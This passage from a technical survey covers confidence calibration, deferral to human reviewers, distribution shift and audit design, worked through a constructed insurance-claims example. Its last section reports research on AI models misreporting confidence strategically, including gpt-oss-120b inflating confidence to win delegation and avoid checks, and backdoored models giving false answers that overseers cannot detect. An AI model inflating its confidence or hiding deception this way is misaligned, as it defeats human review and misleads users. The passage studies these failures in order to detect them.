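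Exaggeration also breaks the contract. One simple version of the transformation multiplies the odds of being right by $e \approx 2.72$, which turns a report of 0.80 into 0.92. In the constructed claims case, a reviewer applying the threshold of 0.9 would then approve drafts that need checking. Reviewers who discover the exaggeration may discount every number, including the accurate ones, but the experiment was too short to test this. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the advice can mislead users, and they don't recommend the method for practical use.

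Understating confidence may be more useful for training people. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices learned to recognize cancerous blood cells. They practiced with predictions from a network that was 94% accurate, then worked without it. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw none. Only the first group became better calibrated, though all three improved their accuracy by roughly three percentage points.

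The novices had been far too certain, and the cautious display seems to have reduced their certainty. Understating confidence helped in this experiment and exaggerating it helped in the earlier one, so neither supports a general rule that uncalibrated numbers are better. A training course can use a cautious display, labeled as such, while the live system keeps the calibrated number.

### What a high-confidence flag misses

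In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 mark handwritten examinations and compared its marks with the official ones. For each part of a question, the output included a confidence level and sometimes a request for human review.

In AI grading of the examinations that select India's Physics Olympiad team, 1,724 of 1,898 parts had high confidence and no request for review. In 87 of these (5.0%), the AI mark differed from the official mark by more than one point. The study's rounded error rates imply about 147 such differences in all, so roughly a third of the other 174 parts, which were flagged, had a large difference. The flags were therefore informative, but more than half of the large differences were in unflagged parts, which an examiner who relied on the flags would not review.

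Some of the official marks may be wrong, since people find it hard to award partial credit consistently. Pathak and colleagues recommend that examiners use the flags to decide what to inspect first, but make the final decision themselves. If examiners can't inspect everything, they should also check a random sample of unflagged parts. A sample of 200 should contain about ten large differences, enough to estimate roughly how many the flags miss.

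### When deferrals exceed the hours available

*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) criticizes earlier research on deferral for neglecting the limits of human capacity. In the constructed claims case, the cost rule sends 2,000 claims a month to review. If reviewers can handle only 1,500, the backlog grows by 500 a month and reaches two months' work after six months. Reviewers who rush to keep up will probably make more mistakes, which also lowers the best threshold.

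The insurer could instead accept 500 of the claims at 0.70, at an extra cost of 10 each. This would raise the monthly bill from 21,000 to 26,000 and selective risk from 2.75% to 4.4%. If the insurer could review only 1,000 claims a month, selective risk would reach 5.8%, exceeding a 5% error budget. The contract should therefore specify at least 1,280 reviews a month, the minimum needed to stay within that budget.

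Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a threshold that changes with the backlog. If $c_e$ is the cost of an error and $M(b)$ is the full cost of deferring one more case when $b$ cases are already waiting, the system should defer when the chance of being right is below

$$\tau(b) = 1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_e}.$$

$M(b)$ includes the price of the review and the delay that the deferral causes. Suppose each waiting claim costs the insurer 0.01 for each review it waits through. With 400 claims waiting, another deferral costs about 4 in delay and 5 for the review, so the threshold is $1 - 9/50 = 0.82$. With 1,000 waiting, the threshold drops to about 0.70. Counting the delay to claims that arrive later would lower it further.

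Lowering the threshold when the system is busy minimizes cost but can exceed the error limit, because the system then accepts less certain cases. The owner has to decide in advance whether claims will wait or the limit may be exceeded. A lower threshold also produces fewer labels, since accepted claims never get the review that would show whether the draft was right.

Reviewers can be overloaded on some days even when the monthly total is within their capacity. For this reason, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets limits for each batch of cases, such as a day's work. Suppose the insurer's reviewers can handle 100 claims a day, or 2,000 in a month of 20 working days. If 90 claims arrive on each ordinary day and 290 on the day after a hailstorm, the monthly total is exactly 2,000. But 190 claims are left unreviewed on the day after the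 storm, and clearing them takes 19 working days because reviewers can handle only 10 extra claims a day.

### What to show, when and to whom

For cases sent to reviewers because of low confidence, the best starting point is to show the evidence and hide the model's verdict and confidence score. A claims reviewer could see the policy clause and the line of the repair invoice that the model relied on, without seeing that it drafted a refusal. The drawback is time, since raters in the fact-checking study took longer with every form of help. If evidence made each claims review 20% longer, a team that could handle 1,500 reviews a month would manage 1,250, fewer than the 5% budget requires.

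Showing the model's answer with a calibrated confidence makes more sense where the model is clearly more accurate than the reviewers. Reviewers should record their own answer and confidence before seeing the model's. The owner can then measure how accurate they are without help, realign the displayed confidence if necessary, and count how often reviewers switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's. If they do this more often than they correct a wrong answer, the owner should remove the display.

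People who audit a random sample of accepted cases should decide before they see the model's verdict or confidence. Their labels are the evidence of whether the contract holds, and if they relied too much on the model, it would look more accurate than it is. New reviewers may benefit from help that experienced ones don't need, so the owner should repeat the comparison with unaided review as the team gains practice and whenever the model changes.

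## Detecting and surviving distribution shift

Every certificate and conformal threshold applies to cases like those in its calibration set. The cases a system handles in use may differ from these, for example after a storm brings in unusual insurance claims, a provider updates its model, or an engineer changes a setting to save memory. This difference is called distribution shift, and it can void a guarantee without visibly changing the certificate.

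### Where the arguments break

The conformal argument depends on a new case's score being equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. If new cases are harder than the calibration cases, their scores land in the top ranks more often. When 25% of new scores exceed the cutoff instead of 10%, coverage falls from 90% to 75%.

The binomial certificate fails at a different step, when its upper limit is applied to new cases with a different error rate. The number of errors in the certification set still follows a binomial distribution, and the limit remains valid for the error rate of the old cases. A larger certification set doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the old rate.

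### Four kinds of shift

The inputs may change while the confidence reports stay accurate. In the constructed claims case, the insurer accepts drafts at 0.99 and 0.92, and 2.75% of the accepted drafts are wrong. Suppose a storm changes the monthly mix to 2,000 claims at 0.99, 5,000 at 0.92 and 3,000 at 0.70. The insurer now accepts 7,000 claims with 420 errors, or 6%, which exceeds a 5% error budget. The cost rule still gives the right decisions, because each level is as accurate as before. To bring the error rate back within budget, the insurer can reweight its old labelled claims to match the new mix and choose a new threshold. Reweighting can't provide information about types of claim missing from the old data.

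A change in base rates affects how often the model is right overall. Suppose the share of wrong drafts doubles from 8.2% to 16.4%, while right drafts keep their usual spread of confidence levels and wrong drafts keep theirs. The odds of being right then fall by the same factor for every claim:

$$\frac{83.6/16.4}{91.8/8.2} \approx 0.46$$

A draft reported at 0.92 confidence now has only an 84% chance of being right, so the insurer should review those claims, while one reported at 0.99 still has about a 98% chance. Multiplying the odds for every draft by 0.46 corrects the reported confidences. The insurer can also estimate the new error rate without labels. In the old data, 64.7% of right drafts and 7.3% of wrong ones had a confidence of 0.99, so the share of claims at 0.99 should fall from 60% to 55.3%, and the insurer can calculate the error rate from the share it observes. This estimate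 will be wrong if the distribution of confidence among right or wrong drafts has also changed.

The most dangerous shift is a change in the relation between confidence and correctness. If the insurer rewrites a policy clause and the model misreads it with full confidence, the claims and the confidence reports may look the same as before, so only new labels can reveal the problem. Fitting a new calibration map to those labels corrects the confidence scores if correct drafts still tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Otherwise, the insurer needs a different signal.

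Finally, the model or its settings may change while the claims stay the same. This shift is the easiest to repair because the insurer already knows the correct decisions for its old claims. It can run those claims through the new system and repeat the calibration and certification. If the outputs are free text, however, people have to judge the new answers.

### Thresholds moved to harder tasks

Shen's *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* tests what happens when an owner reuses a threshold on a new task. Shen chose thresholds for five models on ARC-Challenge (school science) with a 20% risk budget, then applied them to TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The last two columns show the result after Shen fitted a separate temperature for each task, which requires labels from the new task.

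| Model | Accepted | Error rate | Accepted, rescaled | Error rate, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | none accepted |

All five models exceeded the budget. Four of the thresholds accepted nearly every answer, so the error rates on accepted answers were close to those on the whole test. Three of those models had error rates below 20% on ARC-Challenge, where a threshold had little to filter out. Rescaling helped only Gemma3-12B, whose confidence ranked TruthfulQA answers better than the other four models' did. Llama3.1-8B's confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so rescaling couldn't help.

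Kotte ran 16 similar transfers with a 10% risk budget. In some, the models extracted names from news and then from social media or Wikipedia. In others, they answered trivia and then questions people had typed into Google. A fixed threshold exceeded the budget in 14 of the 16 transfers and accepted almost nothing in the other two. On the trivia transfers, between 39% and 56% of accepted answers were wrong.

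These transfers are extreme. The models' error rates on the new data ranged from 40% to 84%, so the abstention floor for a 10% error budget ranged from a third of cases to 82%. Even without any shift, Kotte could certify almost nothing at 10% on these kinds of task, so the 14 failures don't measure the effect of shift alone. The failures still support recomputing the floor from a small labelled sample before any transfer, because reweighting can't lower it.

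### Changing the model's settings

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models fixed and changed only how the models ran. They tested eight small models on four sets of questions with fixed answer options. Each model ran at three levels of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and at four temperatures. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities.

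The table shows set coverage, averaged over the eight models, when the deployed system used 4-bit numbers and a temperature of 0.5. The target was 90%.

| Test | Calibrated at the same settings | Average over other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard questions in many subjects) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia (sorting texts into topics) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

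The fourth test, on choosing actions for a phone, was more stable, with average coverage within a few points of the target.

A change in temperature alone can make a calibrated threshold unreliable. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, and the second option is right. At a temperature of 2, the right option has a probability of 0.33 and a conformal score of $1-0.33=0.67$. At 0.5, its probability is 0.06 and its score is 0.94. A cutoff of 0.7 calibrated at a temperature of 2 would include the right answer at that temperature but exclude it at 0.5. A deferral policy can also fail this way. When the temperature drops from 1 to 0.5, the model's confidence in its wrong answer rises from 0.8 to 0.94, so a policy with a threshold of 0.9 would start accepting that answer.

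Mismatched settings didn't always push coverage below the target. For Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia, average coverage was 94.6%, above the target. The main experiments also don't show how much of the damage comes from quantization, because the calibration temperature varied even in the comparison designed to isolate quantization's effect.

The best repair is to calibrate at the settings the system will use. If the owner doesn't know them, which can happen with a hosted model, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating at every plausible setting and keeping the highest cutoff. On MMLU-Pro this brought coverage back to about 90% or more for all eight models, but the sets grew. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average set grew from 3.5 options to 6.1.

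### Confidence learned in one domain

Training a model to report its confidence can also fail to carry over to new subjects. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics problems to report confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how often it would solve the problem, and after answering, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right. These are the results for the second report of the smaller model, which has 7 billion parameters.

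| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mathematics problems | 78% | 0.028 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.082 | 0.81 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38% | 0.093 | 0.59 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% | 0.296 | 0.67 |

Some of the training did carry over to SimpleQA, where the same model trained only to answer correctly had a higher ECE of 0.789. But an owner who relied on the ECE of 0.028 measured on mathematics would have badly misjudged the model's calibration on obscure facts.

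Good results in the training domain also don't show which method will do better elsewhere. Finlay and colleagues trained another version with the two targets swapped, so that the first report had to predict a single answer and the second the overall success rate. Its ECE was slightly better than the original version's on mathematics, at 0.024, but far worse on SimpleQA, at 0.529 compared with 0.296.

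Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found a case where recalibration did harm. Their method, BASC, needs no correctness labels. It asks the model each calibration question twice, records whether the answers agree, and learns to predict agreement as a proxy for correctness. One version fits a map from token probabilities to agreement. Another first learns a score from the model's internal activations, then fits a map from that score to agreement.

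| ECE on mathematics | Same kind of problems | Moved between two sets of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 |
| Token probabilities with a fitted map | 0.045 | 0.140 |
| Learned score with a fitted map | 0.046 | 0.095 |
| Agreement among 100 new samples | 0.037 | 0.035 |

The fitted map halved the error of token probabilities on familiar problems but increased it on unfamiliar ones. The learned score degraded less, and it was also the best single-answer method when Zollo and colleagues calibrated on one language or set of factual questions and tested on another. Distribution shift hardly affected direct measurement of agreement, presumably because that method has no fitted map to go out of date, but it requires 100 extra answers per question.

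### Weighted conformal prediction

When only the mix of inputs has changed, old labels remain useful if each one counts in proportion to how common its kind of case is now. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed this method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. Each calibration case gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{frequency of inputs like } x \text{ among new cases}}{\text{frequency of inputs like } x \text{ among calibration cases}}.$$

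The cutoff is the smallest score $q$ at which

$$\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w_i \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_i w_i + w_{\text{new}}\Big).$$

As a variation on the constructed claims case, suppose an insurer has nine labelled claims, six for windscreens and three for injuries. In new business, injury claims are twice as common as windscreen claims. Windscreen claims therefore get a weight of $\frac{1/3}{2/3}=0.5$ and injury claims a weight of $\frac{2/3}{1/3}=2$. The insurer wants 80% set coverage for a new injury claim.

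| Labelled claims, by score | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Six windscreen claims, 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.5 each | 3 |
| Injury claim, 0.40 | 2 | 5 |
| Injury claim, 0.60 | 2 | 7 |
| Injury claim, 0.80 | 2 | 9 |

The new claim also has a weight of 2, so the weights add up to 11. The running total has to reach $0.8 \times 11 = 8.8$, which puts the cutoff at 0.80. Without weights, the cutoff would be the eighth smallest score, 0.60, which is too strict now that most claims are for injuries. If the insurer wanted 90% coverage, the running total would have to reach 9.9, but the labelled claims only add up to 9, so the set would have to contain every possible answer.

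Weighting also reduces the amount of evidence. The effective sample size is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2 = 81/13.5 = 6$, so the nine labelled claims provide about as much evidence as six unweighted ones.

The coverage guarantee assumes that the weights are correct and that the model is as likely as before to answer a given input correctly. A rewritten policy clause would break the second assumption, and no set of weights would fix that.

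### Weights for language model prompts

Counting gives the weights when claims come in two types, but prompts are harder to weight because almost every one is unique. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an embedding model to turn each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then trains a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones. If the two groups are equally large and the classifier gives a calibration prompt a 75% chance of being new, the prompt gets a weight of $0.75/0.25=3$.

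An unusual new prompt could have such a large weight that its set would contain every answer. The method therefore replaces $w_{\text{new}}$ with the largest weight among the calibration prompts. This weakens the guarantee, because coverage can fall below the target by an amount that depends on how differently the scores behave on old and new prompts. Nobody can measure that amount without labels for the new prompts.

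Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90% coverage target, every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several missed the target on more than half. The weighted method raised median coverage for every model. It helped most where coverage had been lowest and made the prediction sets only modestly larger.

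Some of the gain may come from caution rather than from better weights. With an effective sample size of 100, the substitute weight can make up as much as 9% of the total. At 9%, the cutoff has to cover 99% of the weighted calibration scores to meet a 90% target. The method also needs a batch of new prompts before it can set the cutoff, so it is better suited to an insurer about to enter a new market than to one reacting to a sudden change.

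### Adaptive conformal inference

In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the size of its prediction sets without modeling the shift. After a set misses the right answer, the method makes the next sets larger, and after each success it makes them slightly smaller.

The same idea works for a deferral policy. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the policy accepts case $t$ and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The threshold changes after every case:

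$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \gamma\,(e_t - \alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a step size of $\gamma = 0.01$, an accepted error raises the threshold by 0.0095 and any other outcome lowers it by 0.0005, so one accepted error offsets 19 other outcomes.

Adding up the changes over $T$ cases gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \alpha + \frac{\tau_{T+1}-\tau_1}{\gamma T} \le \alpha + \frac{1+\gamma-\tau_1}{\gamma T}.$$

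The inequality holds because a threshold above 1 accepts no cases, so the threshold can only fall from there. With a starting threshold of 0.9, accepted errors make up at most 6.1% of the first 1,000 cases and 5.1% of the first 10,000. The proof makes no assumption about how the cases change.

The guarantee is a joint bound on the long-run average, so the policy can still do badly for a week. The update also lowers the threshold until errors use up the whole budget, so the insurer in the constructed case should keep the threshold from falling below 0.9, the level its costs justify.

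Kotte also tested an adaptive threshold, but the update as printed lowers the acceptance threshold after an error, which lets in more cases. Because the update has this sign, the adaptive results are not evidence about the method of Gibbs and Candès.

Adaptive inference also requires checking whether each accepted case was wrong. If nobody checks them, the software records $e_t=0$ every time, and the threshold falls until the policy accepts everything.

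### Errors that nobody sees

Many deferral policies lack those labels, because people review only the deferred cases. In the constructed claims case, reviewers see 2,000 claims a month, all at 0.70 confidence, and find 600 wrong drafts. If accuracy at 0.99 confidence fell from 99% to 95%, accepted errors would more than double, but the reviewers' figures would stay the same.

Complaints fill only part of the gap, because customers will object to wrong refusals but few will report an overpayment. Reweighting the reviewed claims can't fill the rest, since none of them are at 0.99.

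Labels on deferred cases can also mislead because a map fitted only to reviewed claims would have to extrapolate the accuracy at 0.92 and 0.99 from the accuracy at 0.70. To recalibrate properly, the insurer needs some labels from every confidence level it accepts.

### Designing a random audit

A random audit of accepted claims supplies the missing labels. Software picks the claims, and auditors decide them without seeing the model's draft. Suppose 2% of accepted claims are normally wrong, and the insurer wants to notice if the rate rises to 4%. It audits a fixed number each month and raises an alarm if the number of errors reaches a limit. Each limit below keeps the chance of a false alarm under 5%, calculated from the exact binomial distribution.

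| Claims audited | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm at 2% | Chance of an alarm at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 errors | 4.9% | 55% |
| 400 | 14 errors | 3.3% | 73% |
| 600 | 19 errors | 3.6% | 88% |

With 200 audited claims, the insurer would miss a doubling of the error rate almost half the time. A sample of 600 is reasonable. It covers 7.5% of the 8,000 accepted claims and costs 3,000 a month at 5 per review, compared with a total bill of 21,000. The auditors would also catch about 12 wrong drafts in a normal month, which saves 600.

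Auditors' mistakes matter more when errors in the drafts are rare. If auditors wrongly mark 1% of correct drafts as errors, a true error rate of 2% looks like 3%. The insurer should therefore base the alarm threshold on the error rate the same auditors find in a normal month.

The insurer can also use the audit labels for recalibration. If each accepted claim has a 7.5% chance of being audited, each audited claim should count as about 13 accepted claims, while each deferred claim counts once. With these weights, the labelled claims represent the whole month. Choosing audits uniformly at random would select about 450 claims at 0.99 confidence and 150 at 0.92. If the insurer worries more about the 0.92 level, where a small drop in accuracy changes the best decision, it could audit 300 claims from each level and adjust the weights.

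### Anytime-valid monitoring

A monthly test produces a result only at the end of the month. Checking the count every day and stopping at the first bad result would raise the chance of a false alarm, because each check is another chance for random variation to trigger one. Anytime-valid methods allow continuous checking without this problem. An appendix to Kotte's paper describes one that needs labels only for accepted cases.

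It works like Kotte's betting certificates, except that the gambler now bets that the error rate is above its limit. To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, the balance starts at 1 and is multiplied by $0.04/0.02 = 2$ after each audited error and by $0.96/0.98 \approx 0.98$ after each correct draft. At an error rate of 2%, the expected multiplier is exactly

$$0.02 \times 2 + 0.98 \times \frac{0.96}{0.98} = 1,$$

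so the gambler has no advantage. The chance that the balance ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The insurer can look after every audit and raise an alarm at 20. Ten errors in the first 200 audits would be enough.

If the true error rate is 4%, the alarm takes about 400 audits on average, or about 14 working days at 30 audits per day. If it is 8%, the alarm takes about 90 audits, or about 3 working days. The test assumes that the audited claims are a random sample, that the labels are right, and that the insurer fixes the size of each bet before it sees the label.

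A long quiet period delays the alarm. After 1,000 audits at a 2% error rate, the gambler's balance would typically be about 0.002, and the gambler would have to win back the losses before an alarm. The insurer can restart the bet each month, but then every month carries a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one in a year can reach 46%. That risk is acceptable if an alarm leads to an investigation rather than an automatic shutdown.

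Kotte also tested a stricter monitor that gets a label for every case, including deferred ones, which is possible when a program can check every answer. It accepts cases only at thresholds with a good enough past record. It stayed within the 10% limit on all 16 transfers, and it accepted 65% to 97% of cases when the data was easier or the limit was looser.

A monitor can't prevent the first errors after a sudden change. Kotte proves that a policy with labels only on accepted cases can't keep its observed error rate within the limit under every possible shift, since the answer in the first case it accepts might be wrong. The same proof applies to a policy with labels on all cases, which Kotte presents as the solution, because that policy also has to accept a case before learning whether the answer was right.

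### When to tighten, recalibrate or suspend

Some warning signs appear before any labels do. In the constructed case, the insurer handles about 500 claims per working day and accepts 80% of them, with a daily standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. A 6-point change in the acceptance rate in one day is very unlikely to be chance. Another warning sign is that the classifier can tell old prompts from new ones, because it should do no better than chance if nothing has changed. Neither sign shows whether errors have increased, so each should lead to more audits.

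| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The model, prompt, temperature or quantization changes | Suspend automatic acceptance until a threshold passes again on labelled claims rerun through the new system |
| The daily acceptance rate moves by 6 points, or a new type of claim appears | Review all unfamiliar claims and audit more of the others |
| Auditors find 19 errors in 600 claims, or the betting balance reaches 20 | Find out which claims are going wrong, and tighten the threshold if the errors are mostly at 0.92 |
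| New labels show that the confidence numbers are wrong but still rank drafts well | Fit a new map and certify a new threshold on separate new labels |
| Confidence no longer separates right drafts from wrong ones, no threshold passes, or audit labels stop arriving | Suspend automatic acceptance |

Raising the confidence threshold can increase risk if the drop in accuracy is among the highest-confidence predictions. If accuracy at 0.99 fell to 90% and accuracy at 0.92 stayed the same, raising the threshold to 0.99 would increase selective risk from 9.5% to 10%. The insurer would also pay for 2,000 more reviews a month.

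Suspending acceptance for every claim would send 10,000 claims a month to a team that normally reviews 2,000. When the audit traces the errors to one type of claim, the insurer can suspend acceptance for only that type. When the insurer changes models, it can keep the old version running until the new one has its own certificate.

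## How a model can gain by misreporting

A contract normally assumes that the model gains nothing by reporting a false number. But if acceptance brings a reward, such as a fee or a higher score in training, the report that maximizes the reward may differ from the honest one. Because this difference can change whenever the reward does, it is harder to correct than an ordinary calibration error.

### Three causes of a false report

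Suppose a model reports 0.9 confidence in drafts that are right only half the time. It may not know its chances. It may be sounding sure out of habit, because training rewarded that, and would do so whatever the consequences. Or it may be misreporting strategically, which means reporting a confidence it doesn't hold because the report affects what it gains.

Models often don't know their own capabilities, which can make their reports too low as well as too high. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) describes quick experiments in which frontier models estimated their own capabilities badly. Recent models underestimated themselves, and Claude Fable 5.2 predicted about the same score on a capability index as Claude Haiku 5.5, a lower-tier model. A low report is therefore weak evidence that a model is hiding what it can do.

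The small model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for right answers is an example of misreporting out of habit. On one test, its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did, so its reports left out some information the model had about its errors.

To help tell the causes apart, overseers can compare the model's report with another signal from the same model, such as a probe or its answer to a question in a new conversation. They can also compare its reports on the same task when the reward for a high report changes.

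| Cause | Does another signal predict errors better than the report? | Does the report change with the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No | No |
| Trained habit | Yes | No |
| Strategic misreporting | Yes | Yes |

In real cases, a failure to report uncertainty can be combined with an unreliable internal sense of it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested AI agents on a collaborative puzzle in which their partner's instructions could be ambiguous. GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of instructions and GPT-4.1 on 3.5%, and the agents usually went ahead even when they were most uncertain. The paper describes this as a failure to express uncertainty. But the agents' internal uncertainty predicted their errors with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66, so even an agent that reported its uncertainty faithfully would often have misled its partner.

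Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, looked for the same kind of gap in deceptive answers. They had open models rate how likely each answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. In one test, when the prompt demanded a false answer and maximum certainty, Qwen3-32B's average rating was 0.85 for how firmly it could defend the answer, but 0.05 for how likely the answer was to be true.

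Low belief also helped identify deception that models had not been instructed to commit. In two tests that pressured models to mislead, it separated Qwen's deceptive answers from its other answers with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86. Belief in the deceptive answers was still lower when the model judged them in a new conversation, without the original instructions.

This method fails when training has changed what the model treats as true. Asad and colleagues also tested models with a backdoor that makes them answer falsely whenever the prompt contains a trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models had average beliefs of 0.84 and 0.87 in their false answers. For one of the two, none of the three measures (belief, willingness to defend the answer and token probabilities) did much better than chance at picking out the false answers, so to an overseer the false answers would look just like ignorance.

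### Players and payoffs in the Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyzes strategic misreporting as a game between a user and an AI agent. The user could be a programmer working through a list of feature requests. For each task, the agent privately learns its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. The user then either delegates the task or does it without help.

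In the paper's numerical version, a finished task is worth 1 to the user. Doing it alone always works but takes effort worth 0.50. Delegating costs a fee of 0.10 and succeeds with probability $\rho$. The user should therefore delegate when

$$\rho - 0.10 > 1 - 0.50, \quad \text{that is, when } \rho > 0.60.$$

Easy tasks succeed 85% of the time, so delegating one is worth 0.75 on average. Hard tasks succeed 15% of the time, so delegating one is worth 0.05 on average.

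The agent earns the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. Its only reason to hold back is its reputation, because the game has two rounds and the user remembers the first. Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever pays best. Able agents find 80% of tasks easy, and less able ones find 20% easy. The user doesn't know which kind of agent this is, and learns whether the agent can do a task only after delegating it.

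A user can tolerate some bluffing. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, half of the agents are honest, and strategic agents always report high confidence. Out of 100 tasks, the 50 easy ones all come with a high report, and so do 25 of the hard ones. The chance that a task with a high report succeeds is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.85 + 25 \times 0.15}{75} \approx 0.62,$$

which is just enough to justify delegating. If only 30% of agents were honest, 35 hard tasks would come with a high report and the chance would fall to 0.56. The user should then do every task alone.

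### Why honest reporting unravels

If the user expects every agent to be honest, they will take a high report to mean that the task is easy. Easy tasks fail 15% of the time, so the user will blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Arghal and colleagues prove that, because of this incentive to lie, honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round.

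How often a strategic agent should inflate its reported confidence depends on what it would lose from a failure. If its reputation is good enough to survive a failure, inflating every time is the best response, however much the agent cares about the future.

If a single failure would end the user's trust, the agent has to weigh the two rounds against each other. Let $\delta$ be the weight it puts on the current fee and $1-\delta$ the weight on the next one. Bluffing on a hard task gains the current fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next, so the agent should always inflate when

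$$\delta > 0.85\,(1-\delta), \quad \text{that is, when } \delta > 0.46.$$

A more patient agent should overstate its confidence only some of the time. It still can't stop completely, because a user who expected no bluffs would go back to blaming failures on bad luck, and bluffing would again go unpunished. Users who trust the agent more will forgive more failures, which makes the problem worse.

### Why an agent might under-report

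When the user does a task alone, they learn nothing about whether the agent could have done it. An agent whose payoff depends mainly on later fees may therefore gain when the user refuses even an easy task. Take $\delta = 0.05$, and suppose that a failure would end the user's trust while a low report would preserve it. An honest high report gains the agent $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$ now, but the 15% chance of failure means an expected loss of about $0.15 \times 0.95 \times 0.10 \approx 0.014$ later, so the agent does better by reporting low confidence. Fanny Camara and Nicolas Dupuis described a similar motive in 2015 in human experts, who leave less evidence of whether they were right when they advise against a project.

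If the user delegates only after high reports, an agent that reports low confidence on easier tasks to protect its reputation would do the same on hard tasks, where the risk to its reputation is greater. Strategic agents would then never bluff, so the user would have no reason to punish a failure, and the agent would have no reputation to protect by reporting low confidence.

Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting can persist in equilibrium only if the user treats a low-confidence report as at least as good a sign as a high-confidence one. That makes sense only in the unusual case where strategic agents outnumber honest ones and often reverse their reports. If 30% of agents were honest, the strategic ones would have to report low confidence on easy tasks and high confidence on at least 43% of hard ones.

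Many deferral policies give a model an incentive to overstate its confidence, because doing so helps it avoid being checked. In the hypothetical claims case, a high report gets the model's decision accepted and also avoids the review that could expose the overstatement. Without audits, the insurer is worse off than the user in the game, who at least sees the result of each delegated task.

### How gpt-oss-120b played

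Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the prompt, they explained the payoffs, told the model that it was a highly capable strategic agent, and gave its true chance of success as either 0.85 or 0.15. A false report therefore couldn't be due to the model's ignorance of its chances.

Across 100 combinations of reputation and $\delta$, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that the prompt said it would probably fail. It also reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks, so it hardly ever under-reported. This leaves the theory of under-reporting untested.

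The model inflated less than a perfectly strategic agent would. Where the best response was to inflate every time, it did so 72% of the time. One reason is that it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate. In cases where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. A model that predicted the user more accurately might well inflate more.

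The rate also depended on the prompt, ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions. The 56% came from the version that had the model work out the payoffs of both reports before choosing.

In a second experiment, the model judged its own chances of answering real multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. It answered each question twice, once when simply asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 1, and once as a strategic agent in the game. The experiment used 478 different questions and repeated some of them.

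| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence on right answers minus that on wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy at reports of 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The overconfidence gap doubled, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from lower accuracy, and stated confidence rose by only 0.035. Arghal and colleagues couldn't explain why accuracy fell, and shortening the prompt or allowing longer answers didn't prevent it. The loss of discrimination is better evidence of misreporting. In the game, the model gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 56% of questions, which leaves an overseer no way to rank those answers.

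### Why a skeptical user recovers so little

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much the behavior in the first experiment would harm a user who takes every report at face value. An honest agent would make this user better off than having no agent, and misreporting eliminates 68% of that gain. Even if the user knew exactly how often strategic agents bluff, 71% of the loss would remain.

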